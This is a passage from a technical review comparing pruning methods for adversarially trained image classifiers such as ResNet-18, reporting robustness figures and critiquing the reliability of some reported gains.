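Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed *S2AP* to improve pruning methods such as HYDRA and HARP, which learn a score for each weight or channel. A small change in the scores can alter which weights or channels are kept, so the selection may be unstable. To update the scores, S2AP first shifts them in the direction that most increases the loss on attacked images, calculates the update from there, and then removes the shift. This favours selections that still work when the scores change a little. S2AP also shifts the remaining weights in a similar way during fine-tuning.

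The study's main results concern individual weights, but it also pruned channels from ResNet-18. The unpruned network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.36%.

| Operations removed | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 49.60% | 50.36% | 49.32% | 50.85% |
| 93% | 48.28% | 48.63% | 38.69% | 39.79% |

With three-quarters of its operations removed, the network was about as robust as the original under all four methods. S2AP added between 0.4 and 1.5 points. The study doesn't give clean accuracies or the variation between runs for these networks, so the small gains over the unpruned network are weak evidence that pruning helped. The extra treatment during fine-tuning could also explain part of the gains.

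The HARP result is hard to reconcile with the benchmark. Removing half of the filters from every layer removes roughly 75% of the operations, so the first row here is probably comparable to the benchmark's 50% column. The unpruned networks were almost equally robust, but the pruned ones scored 49.60% in one study and 42.73% in the other. This gap is larger than many of the effects that researchers attribute to pruning itself. The S2AP study used TRADES in all three stages, and a difference in training procedure could explain the gap.

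The unstructured pruning experiments separate the effect of deletion from that of fine-tuning. After HARP removed 90% of ResNet-18's individual weights, accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.42% before fine-tuning and 49.47% after. Deletion therefore did no measurable harm, at least when HARP used attacked images to choose which weights to delete. With 99% removed, accuracy was 40.99% before fine-tuning and 42.24% after.

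Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive robust optimization method based on structured pruning and adversarial training*, reported much larger gains from filter pruning. Their method alternates between training and pruning. It scores each filter by how strongly its weights affect the loss on attacked images:

score = (1/n) × the sum of (w × ∂L/∂w)² over the filter's n non-zero weights

The method removes the filters with the lowest scores. It also tries different schedules for training and pruning, and increasingly uses those that improve accuracy. The table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. FRFP is an earlier method that uses the same score with a fixed schedule.

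| Method | 50% of parameters removed | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm | 77.56% / 45.02% | 60.84% / 32.25% | 41.02% / 23.78% |
| FPGM | 76.33% / 42.53% | 48.21% / 24.57% | 15.66% / 8.09% |
| FRFP | 80.70% / 48.54% | 79.00% / 46.25% | 69.22% / 37.24% |
| Adaptive schedule | 82.50% / 58.30% | 79.90% / 62.36% | 73.60% / 52.13% |

The unpruned network scored 80.34% and 49.50%, so the adaptive method apparently made it almost 13 points more robust while removing 70% of its parameters. This result is doubtful because Cao and colleagues describe adversarial training on attacked images generated from the test set, which would train the network on the images later used to measure its robustness. Accuracy under attack also rose by 4 points between 50% and 70% pruning while clean accuracy fell, which is odd.

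The results for the older methods are more plausible. FPGM held up well under FGSM in the 2023 comparison of standard networks, but here it lost 7 points of accuracy under PGD at a pruning ratio of 50% and 25 points at 70%. Much of the 25-point loss reflects the collapse in clean accuracy. FRFP lost only 1 and 3 points at the same ratios. Choosing filters by their effect on attacked images may therefore help, but the methods may also differ in how they retrain the network.

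### Deleting weights without retraining

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) tested unstructured pruning on MNIST. When they removed 80% of an adversarially trained network's weights and retrained it, its accuracy under PGD attack fell very little, by only slightly more than the variation between their five runs.

They also simulated hardware faults by setting some of the remaining weights to zero at random, without retraining. Disabling 40% of the unpruned network's weights reduced average clean accuracy from 98.4% to 70.4% and accuracy under PGD from 91.2% to 60.5%. The outcome depended heavily on which weights failed, with standard deviations of about 30 points. Adversarially trained networks began to lose clean accuracy at lower fault rates than standard ones.

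These faults amount to random pruning without fine-tuning, and they did far more damage than removing twice as many weights by magnitude and then retraining. Dangarikar and Merkel suspect that adversarial training produces a decision boundary that resists perturbed images but is easily disturbed by changes to the weights. If this also applies to filters in a ResNet, a network trained to resist attacks would depend more than a standard one on retraining and on careful selection of the filters to remove.
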